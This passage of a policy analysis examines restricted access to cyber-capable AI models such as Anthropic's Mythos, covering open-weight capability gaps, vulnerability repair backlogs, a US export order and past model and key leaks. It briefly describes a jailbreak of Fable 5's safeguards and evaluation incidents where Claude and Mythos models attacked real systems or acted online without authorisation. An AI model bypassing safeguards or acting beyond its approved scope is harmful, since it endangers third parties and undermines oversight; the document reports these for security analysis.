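The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that in the spring, the version of Mythos Preview given to partners completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its earlier trend for cyber capabilities, though only Mythos Preview had passed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reported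 that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken the newer Mythos 5 on the corporate attack. Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor on that test had lasted about three months.

A second closed model does not give every attacker the capability, because OpenAI also checks who may use its most permissive cyber models. Open-weight models matter more, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If the July estimate applied to Mythos Preview, announced in April, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November.

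Whether one has appeared depends on the test:

- Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber capability.
- The testing company Vals had models attack simulated corporate networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, against 81% for OpenAI's best restricted cyber model, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3.
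- The Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of five US commercial models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

None of these results shows that an open-weight model matches Mythos overall. A Security did not test Mythos, and web applications with planted flaws are much simpler than an operating system. GLM-5.3 came out after June, so if open models trail closed ones by six to seven months, it would match closed models from some point between December 2025 and May 2026, a range that starts well before Mythos Preview. Even so, a weaker model is enough for an attacker if it can find a flaw the victim has not fixed.

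For some tasks, Mythos's abilities were barely exclusive even at the start. In April the security company AISLE gave eight other models the function containing a FreeBSD operating system flaw that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the flaw, including a small open model, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models hunt the*. Their task was easier than Mythos's because they had been shown where to look. Results were uneven on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and one open model called the faulty code safe.

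Anthropic's forecast therefore looks about right for open-weight models, but OpenAI seems to have caught up sooner than predicted. However, new releases can renew the lead. Anthropic has released newer versions of Mythos since April, so partners may stay several months ahead of what anyone can download. Each new version can find flaws that the last one missed, which gives defenders another head start and more flaws to repair.

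### What partners found

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found 5,500 more by scanning open-source software between April and October, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. More than 33,000 had received a critical or high severity rating by early October.

The partner figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic considers it an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, or about 645,000 flaws. That estimate could be too high if the partners who answered were the ones who had used the model most. Outsiders can't check, because the raw answers are not public and partners have good reason not to publicize flaws in their own products.

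The October figures did not include how many of these flaws partners had fixed. In April, Anthropic had promised to report within 90 days on the vulnerabilities fixed, as far as it could disclose them. In its May update, it said it could not yet describe most of its partners' findings without putting users at risk. That risk justifies withholding the details of an unpatched flaw, but it doesn't explain why partners could not report a total.

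Partners may have fixed many flaws. *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis by KIberblick, points out that the public record does not include flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and patch quietly. Companies can also fix flaws they find themselves faster than those outsiders report, since nobody has to persuade them that the flaw is real. According to Techzine, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks in the spring. Those repairs did not depend on restricted access, because the customers used a publicly available Opus model.

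### How many flaws maintainers fixed

The best public data on repairs covers only open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, and a message archived by Openwall (2026) preserves the figures from May.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
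| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers released about 100 patches a month over this period, while Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 650 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken and maintainers will decide that some real bugs do not need fixing. Patches also naturally come later than reports. Still, the gap between reports and patches was three times as large in November as in May.

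The delay starts before a maintainer receives a report. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic says that human review limits the rate, and that it has not yet reported some confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. Attackers with a comparable model would not have to wait for this review.

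Critics judge the results more harshly. In June, security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to understand why. He called this a big problem. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted just 217 fixes. The count from VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is too low. KIberblick compared it with the dashboard and found that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas maintainers had released patches for 629.

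VulnCheck also interpreted about 1,650 duplicate entries as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic left them unreported. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), by VulnCheck researcher Garrity, identifies 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence of rediscovery.

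The reports take time to check, and many describe minor problems. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that serious. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program used by billions of devices, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. In late October, they began accepting low- and medium-severity reports only in public because so many were arriving from all sources. Attackers can now read those reports as soon as the maintainers can.

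VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, in which case the head start is less useful than the totals suggest. It could also mean that users installed the patches in time, which is the program's purpose. The count is consistent with both explanations.

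All this evidence concerns a small part of the program. If partners had repaired just 1% of the 129,000 flaws they found, they would have made 1,290 repairs, twice the number in the open-source data. So nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can say how much the head start has achieved. But the open-source figures show that more months of exclusivity would lead to few additional repairs in open-source projects unless maintainers got more help.

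Anthropic has put more money into using the model than into paying people to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. In April it committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In August it added $35 million, also in credits, for organizations that help open-source maintainers, partly to patch live vulnerabilities. Credits can pay for a model to write a patch, but not for a volunteer's time to check whether the patch breaks something else.

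### Defenders who are left out

A related objection is that restriction gives a head start only to defenders who have access. A hospital without access cannot use the model to find flaws in its own systems, so it will be unprepared when comparable models become common and attackers use them.

How much this matters depends on whose software has the flaw. When a partner finds a bug in Linux and the maintainers fix it, every Linux user, including the hospital, can install the patch. Nobody in Glasswing is likely to examine the scheduling program that a contractor wrote for the hospital ten years ago.

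Wider access would help such organizations only if they could act on the results. A joint report from the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, three bodies that publish security guidance, concluded that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, according to CyberScoop. If so, a longer list of flaws would not help an organization that can't fix the ones already on its list. But the model can also help with repairs. Anthropic reported in June that many partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release.

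Defenders without access to a restricted model may turn to the same open-weight models as attackers. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, told reporters that the low cost of these models gives defenders a strong incentive to use them, according to the-geek.ru. The same report suggested that limits on closed models may work less well than their developers hoped.

### The US export-control order of June 2026

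On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. From what the company had seen, the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

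PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that talks between officials and Amazon CEO Andy Jassy had prompted the order. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

#### Who lost access and who kept it

Because Anthropic cut off everyone, the general public lost Fable 5 and Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

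Two US partners, Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, also confirmed that they still had the older Mythos Preview a week later, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, observed that access depended on the export rule and not on merit. The order was an inconvenience for American partners with the preview, but it ended ENISA's head start soon after the agency had reportedly joined in the June expansion.

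On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of US organizations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). The controls ended on 30 June after 18 days, about a tenth of a six-month lead.

While the controls were in force, security leaders called on the government to lift them, arguing that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The head-start argument supports their position if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak. In that case, attackers could have used other models to find the same minor flaws throughout those 18 days, so the order would have slowed only the defenders.

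#### The case for government control

The government had better reasons to step in than Anthropic's account of the jailbreak suggests. Millions of people who would suffer from a major attack have no say in who Anthropic gives access to or how good its filters are, and the company earns money from wider use. Officials may also know from intelligence work who is trying to obtain the model, and may have to act before they can explain why.

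The timing also gave them reason for doubt. On 2 June Anthropic repeated that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards robust enough for general access to such capabilities. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic answered that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. But it also expected someone to find one eventually. An official who read both statements could reasonably have wanted more time.

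Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the legal process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The two sides therefore disagreed more about what evidence and procedure the government needs to use this power than about whether it should have it.

The order was a crude way to use that power. Nationality predicts poorly who will leak or misuse a model, and the rule excluded even allied agencies and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted partners because of a reported weakness in Fable 5's filters. Those partners already worked with fewer filters, so bypassing Fable 5's filters would have gained them little.

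The law firm Greenberg Traurig considered the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Since October, the government and Anthropic have together reviewed each applicant for the least restricted tier. This is more careful than the order because officials can object to a particular organization before it gets a login, while the other partners keep working.

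### When a short delay is enough

Whether a restricted-access program that leaks is worthwhile depends on the alternative. It is almost always better for defenders than an unfiltered public release, because a few stolen logins reach far fewer attackers than a product on open sale. But every partner adds some risk compared with keeping the model inside Anthropic, and the repairs that partner makes have to outweigh it.

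With the earlier illustrative figures of 200 partners and a 1% yearly risk each, the provider should expect about one leak in six months. If one leak in 20 leads to serious harm, the expected number of serious incidents is 0.05. The program then prevents more harm than it causes if one serious incident does less than roughly 20 times the harm that six months of repairs prevent. If only one leak in 100 is serious, the threshold rises to roughly 100 times.

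A theft of one company's customer records would probably fall below either threshold if partners are making repairs at a good rate, but an attack that shut down hospitals or power supplies across a country might not. Anthropic estimates that a major attack through most members' code could affect more than 100 million people, which increases both the harm from a leak and the value of fixing that code first.

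Under the head-start view, controls should be tightest at the beginning and can be relaxed as users install patches and similar models appear elsewhere. In the first weeks partners have repaired almost nothing, and a thief can use a flaw without waiting for a review, a patch or an update. The April group reportedly got access on the day of the announcement. If its members had been hostile and skilled, the defenders would have had no head start.

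The argument also depends on defenders being able to repair the weakness. It fits software because a patch can remove a flaw for good. It would be much weaker for a model that helped people make biological weapons, because a few months' notice would not be enough to produce and distribute a vaccine, and one early misuse could do more harm than the delay had prevented.

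## Where leaks start, and whether weak partners can be identified in advance

The first three views imply different things about where leaks start and how to prevent them. If security depends on the weakest partner, most leaks should come from organizations with poor security. If entry standards work, a careful review should be able to identify those organizations so they can be refused access. If the provider has to enforce the controls itself, rules in its own software should be able to stop most leaks, whoever makes the mistake.

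Only a few leaks of restricted models are publicly known. Two large thefts of business data, from customers of the online services Snowflake and Drift, add evidence about what happens when hundreds or thousands of organizations hold credentials for the same service.

### Approved people who gave the model away

In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, let researchers apply for access to LLaMA, a family of language models. Meta approved applicants from universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories case by case, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Approved researchers received the weights. In early March someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly.

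Meta did not deny the leak. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its approach to sharing. It also sent takedown requests, and one copy disappeared from GitHub, but these requests could not remove copies that people had already downloaded. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, called this the worst outcome because the general public still had little access, while any malicious person who looked for the model could get it.

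Futurism inferred that the leaker was most likely someone with early access. Meta's wording does not rule out an impostor, whom a stricter identity check might have caught. If the leaker was a real researcher, checking their affiliation would have confirmed only that they worked where they said they did.

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat. The model leaked even though Mistral had given it to only a few selected customers.

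The leaked copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a provider trace a file's source. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used it to find the customer. A watermark may deter an employee from leaking a model, but it does not recover leaked weights. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was already old. Mensch apparently left a comment under the post suggesting the user consider giving credit.

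The third leak was a protest. On 26 November 2024, artists whom OpenAI had invited to test its unreleased video generator, Sora, published access to it online. They said OpenAI was using them for publicity (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). Strangers made videos with the tool until OpenAI shut it down about three hours later, according to Futurism. OpenAI could do this because it hosted the model and the artists had never held the weights. But it had to suspend early access for everyone, including testers who had done nothing wrong.

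The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that OpenAI had told its testers to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private. The artists who leaked the model broke that rule on purpose. They said they came to see the program as publicity only after joining it, so a background check at the start would not have found this grievance.

### Keys left in public code

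In 2025 a technical employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI left an API key in public code on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Some were unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and others appeared to have been trained on internal data belonging to SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for keys, alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April.

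Vetting partners could not have prevented this leak, because an employee of xAI, the provider, made the mistake. xAI's software would have limited the damage if it had made keys expire after seven days and restricted each key to one project. The leaked key would then have stopped working in early March and would not have given access to 60 models.

In July, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US government cost-cutting body, published a script containing a second key. The key gave access to at least 52 models, one of them created four days earlier. The employee removed the code after a warning, but the key kept working, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The original, more detailed report on the first leak identifies the leaker as an xAI employee, whereas the KrebsOnSecurity article says that both leakers worked for DOGE.

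Of the leaks of restricted models described here, the July leak is the one that a check on the person would most likely have prevented. The employee had already broken Treasury Department policy by sending unencrypted personal information. However, several government agencies had given the employee access to sensitive databases, so a provider that relied on the government's judgment would have approved the application. KrebsOnSecurity does not explain how the employee got the key. It may have come with the government job or from earlier work at one of Musk's companies. If it came from the earlier work, it was a forgotten credential that xAI should have deleted.

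### An expert evaluator with an open connection

In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems, though no unapproved person used the models. These incidents were still containment failures, because containment also means keeping a model within its approved purposes, which did not include attacking real companies.

Anthropic hired the security firm Irregular to help test its models' hacking skills. The tests should have run in sealed environments, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet, and neither company knew. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September and said Irregular had built all the evaluations involved.

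Irregular would probably have scored very well in any review of its security knowledge. It tests models and audits security for AI developers and governments. Several of its staff, with researchers from RAND and other organizations, wrote *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the whole field. A questionnaire would not have helped either, because if Anthropic had asked whether the test environment had an internet connection, Irregular would presumably have answered no in good faith.

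Anthropic shares the blame. It admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, and that its big security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It now asks testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to keep API keys outside the environment. These checks concern the state of a system on a particular day, which can't be judged from the tester's reputation. Anthropic is preparing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5.

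Despite its expertise, the UK government's AI Security Institute also had a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during the institute's own tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

### How often a trusted person was the cause

The table covers these cases and the April 2026 access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its last column is a judgment made in hindsight.

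| Case | Who held access | What failed | Where the cause lay | Would vetting have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers | Someone published the weights | Probably a partner | Only if the leaker was an impostor |
| Mistral, 2024 | A few early customers | An employee published the weights | Partner | Unlikely |
| Sora, 2024 | Invited artists | Testers opened access in protest | Partner | Unlikely |
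| xAI, spring 2025 | Company staff | An employee published a key | Provider | No partner to vet |
| xAI, July 2025 | A government employee | The employee published a key | The employee; xAI may share it | Possibly |
| Claude evaluations, 2026 | A testing firm | An environment had an open connection | Vendor and provider | Unlikely |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A vendor's contractor | The contractor reportedly shared access | Vendor and provider | Unlikely |

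In four of the seven cases, an authorized person appears to have given others access on purpose. All four people would have passed a hardware key or identity check, assuming the LLaMA leaker was an approved researcher. In two more cases, an authorized person published a key by mistake. None of the seven began with an outsider stealing a password.

These cases support the basic claim of the weakest-link view, because one holder was enough to cause each leak. They give less support to the idea that this holder will be an organization with visibly poor security, since the sources included a provider, a specialist security firm and a group of artists.

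The provider could have limited the damage in every case. Meta and Mistral could have kept the weights on their own servers. Shorter-lived keys would have helped xAI, and a separate permission for Mythos would have helped Anthropic in April. OpenAI could have accepted requests only from registered network addresses, although a determined protester could still have passed on strangers' requests from an approved address. These measures look easier in hindsight than they were, and each has a drawback. Meta, for example, wanted researchers to have the weights so that they could study and modify the models.

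### One careless customer at a time

Snowflake stores and analyzes business data for companies. From April 2024, a criminal group signed in to customers' accounts with stolen passwords, copied the data and demanded money. Google's security company Mandiant counted about 165 affected organizations, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. CyberScoop described the 165 as potentially exposed, so fewer may have lost data. Reported victims included Ticketmaster and Santander.

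The criminals did not have to break into Snowflake's own systems. In every case that Mandiant handled, they had used a customer's credentials. Infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers, had collected most of them, and the oldest infection dated from November 2020. The accounts had three weaknesses in common:

- They did not require a second factor, so a password was enough.
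- Their owners had not changed the stolen passwords, in some cases for years.
- They did not limit sign-in to approved network addresses.

The Snowflake campaign is the best evidence that failures cluster in weak members. Snowflake had more than 9,820 customers, according to CyberMaterial (2024), so the campaign affected about 1.7% of them, somewhat more than the 1% yearly risk assumed in earlier examples. At 1.7% per partner, the chance of at least one leak would be about 57% for 50 partners and 97% for 200.

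Those figures may be too high for a program like Glasswing. Snowflake is a known case because a campaign hit so many of its customers, and most services don't suffer such a campaign every year. Its customers could also rely on passwords alone, while Anthropic requires members of its program to attest that they use a second factor. On the other hand, someone who wants Mythos has only a few hundred organizations to choose from and may try much harder at each one.

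The reports also do not say how many unharmed customers had the same weaknesses, so it is unclear how well the missing controls distinguished victims from other customers. If 2,000 customers had lacked a second factor, the criminals would have stolen from about 8% of them and none of the rest. If 8,000 had lacked one, the share would have been about 2%, and the missing control would have been a much poorer predictor of theft.

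Some of the weakness lay with the customers' contractors. Mandiant found infections on computers that contractors also used for games and pirated software. According to The Stack, one contractor's laptop can give access to the systems of several organizations, often with administrator rights. A partner could therefore secure all its own machines and still have a login stolen through a contractor it shares with other organizations. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could also inadvertently pass on what they have learned about one company's systems to another.

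Snowflake then announced that it was working on a plan to require customers to use a second factor to sign in. It had let the affected customers leave this control off. Requiring it of every customer would have blocked sign-in with only a stolen password at all 165 organizations, without anyone having to identify the careless ones in advance.

### One flaw that exposed hundreds of companies

The Drift thefts of 2025 began at a single vendor, Salesloft, which owns Drift, a chat tool for sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores records about a company's buyers, so Drift held an access token for each of these customers.

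Intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account in March, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took access tokens, according to Forrester's *The Abyss Of The Salesloft-Salesforce Breach May Reach The Challenger Deep*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 to 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might have lost data, according to CyberScoop.

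Strong sign-in at the customers made no difference, because each token stood for permission that the customer had already given to Drift.

Good security outside Salesloft did not help much either. The security company Palo Alto Networks confirmed in *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) that it was among the victims. It lost mostly business contact details and basic customer records, and its products were unaffected. The company later became a launch partner in Project Glasswing. An inspector who examined its own systems in July 2025, a month before the theft, could have given it an excellent report and missed the weakness, which was at Salesloft.

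Okta, which sells sign-in systems, also used Drift, and the intruders tried to use one of Okta's tokens. They failed because Okta accepted connections only from network addresses it had listed in advance, according to its *The Salesloft incident*. Okta has a commercial interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, and the Snowflake victims lacked the same control. Thieves stole tokens from another business application, Gainsight, starting in late October 2025, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that the company again escaped harm.

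Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that few companies restrict addresses this way because someone has to set up the list by hand and get help from every vendor involved. A provider of a restricted model can more easily insist on it, because it can refuse to serve a partner until the partner has registered its addresses, as OpenAI does by default for programs that use GPT-6 Cyber. The work is also much more manageable for 200 partners than for thousands of customers.

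Drift also shows how one theft can lead to another. Larsen and colleagues found that the intruders searched the stolen records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and Snowflake tokens. A Mythos key that an engineer had pasted into a support request would have been just as easy to find.

Snowflake and Drift represent the two extremes in the earlier calculation about shared causes. The Snowflake thefts depended on weaknesses at individual customers, and nearly all customers escaped. At Drift, one failure put more than 700 organizations at risk in the same ten days. Forrester says more than 700 companies used Drift, which would mean the theft threatened almost every customer, but Forrester may simply be repeating Google's count of possible victims.

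For Mythos, the equivalents of Drift are the cloud hosts, the sign-in services that many partners share, and Anthropic's own system for checking permissions. Removing the ten least careful partners would not reduce the risk from any of these.

### What the Verizon figures add

Verizon, a US telecommunications company, publishes the best-known yearly count of data breaches. Third parties, such as suppliers, were involved in 48% of the breaches in its 2026 report, up from 30% in the 2025 report, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). The share in the 2024 report was 15%, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). The 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and, according to Verizon (2026), uses data from 2025.

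A share of 48% means that about half of breached organizations could not have prevented the breach by looking only at their own systems. It is not the probability that a given supplier will cause a breach. Mass thefts such as the one at Drift may explain part of the increase, because one failure at a supplier can add hundreds of breaches to the count.

The same report found that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches and by abusing credentials in 13%, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. It was the first time in 19 years that flaws ranked ahead of credentials. Attackers also use credentials after they get in, so the 13% understates how much credentials matter. Stolen credentials played some part in 39% of breaches, according to SpyCloud, a company that sells data about stolen passwords. An outsider who wants to use a hosted model through a partner needs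 either a credential or control of an approved user's computer, and a software flaw can provide that control.

People contributed to 62% of breaches, but the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* explains that this figure includes employees who fell for a trick or made a mistake. It therefore doesn't measure how often insiders act on purpose, as the Sora testers did.

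Verizon's most useful figures for a provider show how often and how quickly organizations fix security weaknesses. Only 23% of third-party organizations had fully fixed missing or weak second-factor protection on their cloud accounts, according to Expert Insights. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports that organizations took almost eight months to resolve half of their problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions. If a provider finds these weaknesses at a partner, withholding access until they are fixed would probably work faster than only asking for repairs, which might leave the provider waiting until competitors have caught up and the restriction has lost most of its value.

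### Whether an outsider can spot the weak partner first

Outsiders can predict some breaches without help from the organizations concerned. For *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues collected 258 measurements of each organization's network, such as misconfigured servers and spam sent from its addresses, and tested a statistical model on more than 1,000 incidents from 2013 and 2014. The model identified 90% of the organizations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

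That is an impressive result, but a rating with the same accuracy would still produce many false alarms in a group where most partners are careful. In the earlier group of ten weak and 190 careful partners, it would flag nine of the weak partners and 19 of the careful ones. If the provider turned away all 28, the yearly chance of at least one leak would fall from 71.2% to about 24%, but about two-thirds of the rejected organizations would have been careful ones.

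A better use of such a rating is to decide whom to inspect. At the price of a US defense contractor's assessment, inspecting the 28 would cost about $2.9 million, compared with $21 million for all 200, though it would miss the tenth weak partner.

The study's accuracy may not carry over to restricted models. Networks and attacks have changed since 2014, and the study covered breaches of any kind rather than leaks of one model. Measuring a company's servers also wouldn't identify a contractor who might leak a model to impress friends in a chat channel.

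Stolen passwords may be a more direct warning. About 80% of the accounts in the Snowflake thefts had previously exposed credentials. A provider that searched criminal markets for its customers' logins could, in principle, have warned most of the victims. SpyCloud reports a similar pattern for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. It found that 73% of victims had an infostealer infection or a credential leak in the year before the attack.

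The 73% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many companies that escaped ransomware also had a leak or infection that year. If only 10% did, the warning sign would be about seven times as common among victims. If 60% did, it would be only slightly more common among victims, and a provider that rejected applicants for having it would turn most of them away. SpyCloud sells this kind of warning, so it has a reason to present it as useful.

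The evidence for questionnaires is weaker. The person filling one in may overstate the organization's security, as the defense contractor MORSECORP did, or may not know the answer, as would probably have happened at Irregular. Certificates add an outsider's judgment, which helps with both problems, but the US program for defense contractors is too new to show whether certified companies have fewer breaches.

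A provider can remove by rule the weaknesses that outsiders detect most reliably. A missing second factor predicts trouble, as do old passwords, permanent keys and connections from unknown addresses, but a provider can refuse access in each case. A rating based on these weaknesses would then be little help in judging the partners that remain. The remaining risk would come mostly from infected computers, shared vendors and approved people who decide to help someone else, and none of the evidence here shows that vetting can predict the last of these.

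Vetting is still useful because, unlike software, it can keep out impostors, organizations with no legitimate use for the model, and applicants with a record of careless handling, such as the DOGE employee.

### Leaks that nobody reports

The known leaks are a biased sample of all leaks. The people who leaked LLaMA, Mistral's model and Sora did so publicly. GitGuardian found the xAI keys because it searches public code for exposed keys. A member of the April group went to a journalist. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service with a working login would not publicize it, so the known cases probably include too many hobbyists and protesters and too few serious thieves. This may partly explain why four of seven leaks began with a willing insider, since people who leak to make a point want others to notice.

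The organizations best placed to discover a leak may be slow to look. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared Anthropic's incidents with an earlier one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In both cases, the company that had caused the harm held the main records and examined them only after an outside event. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January. A later search started from 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A small partner with no spare staff is unlikely to search its records this thoroughly.

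Sharing more incident reports would help. In a ranking by Gekker and colleagues, more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research placed this second in importance among priorities for AI security, behind a national policy to deter theft and sabotage by other states. But a partner that reports its own leak may lose access to the model and its customers' trust, and it may never be questioned if it stays silent.

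The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because when a provider turns away an applicant who would have leaked the model, there is no incident to report. Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many applicants they reject and why, and how many approved accounts they later close for sharing access or breaking security rules.

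## How quickly unauthorized use is found and stopped

The four views disagree most about whether a provider can end a leak before it does much harm. If the provider can cut off a stolen account within an hour, a program with some careless partners may still be reasonably safe. If stolen accounts tend to work for weeks, or if an hour is long enough to do serious damage, the provider has to prevent leaks or accept them in exchange for a head start.

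### Why duration matters as much as the number of leaks

The number of stolen accounts that outsiders hold at a typical moment depends on how often they compromise an account and how long they keep it:

average number of compromised accounts in use = compromises per year × average duration in years

Suppose intruders compromise 20 accounts a year among 200 partners. That is one account for every ten partners, much worse than the 1% rate assumed in earlier examples. If each account stays usable for two weeks, outsiders have an average of 0.77 working accounts (20 × 14/365). If the compromises happen at random times, they have at least one a little over half the time. If each account stays usable for only an hour, the average falls to about 0.002 (20 × 1/8,760), and outsiders have access for about 20 hours a year.

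Matching that through prevention alone would be difficult. If nine out of ten compromises were prevented but the rest lasted two weeks, the average would fall to 0.077, still more than 30 times the one-hour figure.

The average duration of unauthorized use depends heavily on the compromises that nobody notices. Suppose 20 accounts are compromised in a year, and the provider closes 19 of them within an hour but misses the last one for six months. The average number in use over the year is then 0.5, almost all of it due to that one account. So the provider needs both a fast response to alarms and credentials that expire even if nobody raises one.

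The provider cannot end access to copied weights by closing an account, so the number of stolen copies can only grow. If the chance of such a theft were 5% a year, the expected number of thefts after five years would be 0.25. That is more than 100 times the average number of stolen accounts in the one-hour case, even if no thief shared the copy. A stolen copy loses its value only when equally good models become easy to get.

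### How long stolen access has lasted

The April group reportedly used the model for about two weeks before Bloomberg's report. The first of the two leaked xAI keys still worked 59 days after a security company warned the employee who published it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds two cases in which attackers used stolen keys to access ordinary Claude models, not Mythos. People linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took a victim's AI keys from its software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. In the spring, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against political parties and media. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the rightful owners.

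The table applies the formula to some of these durations, again with 20 compromises a year.

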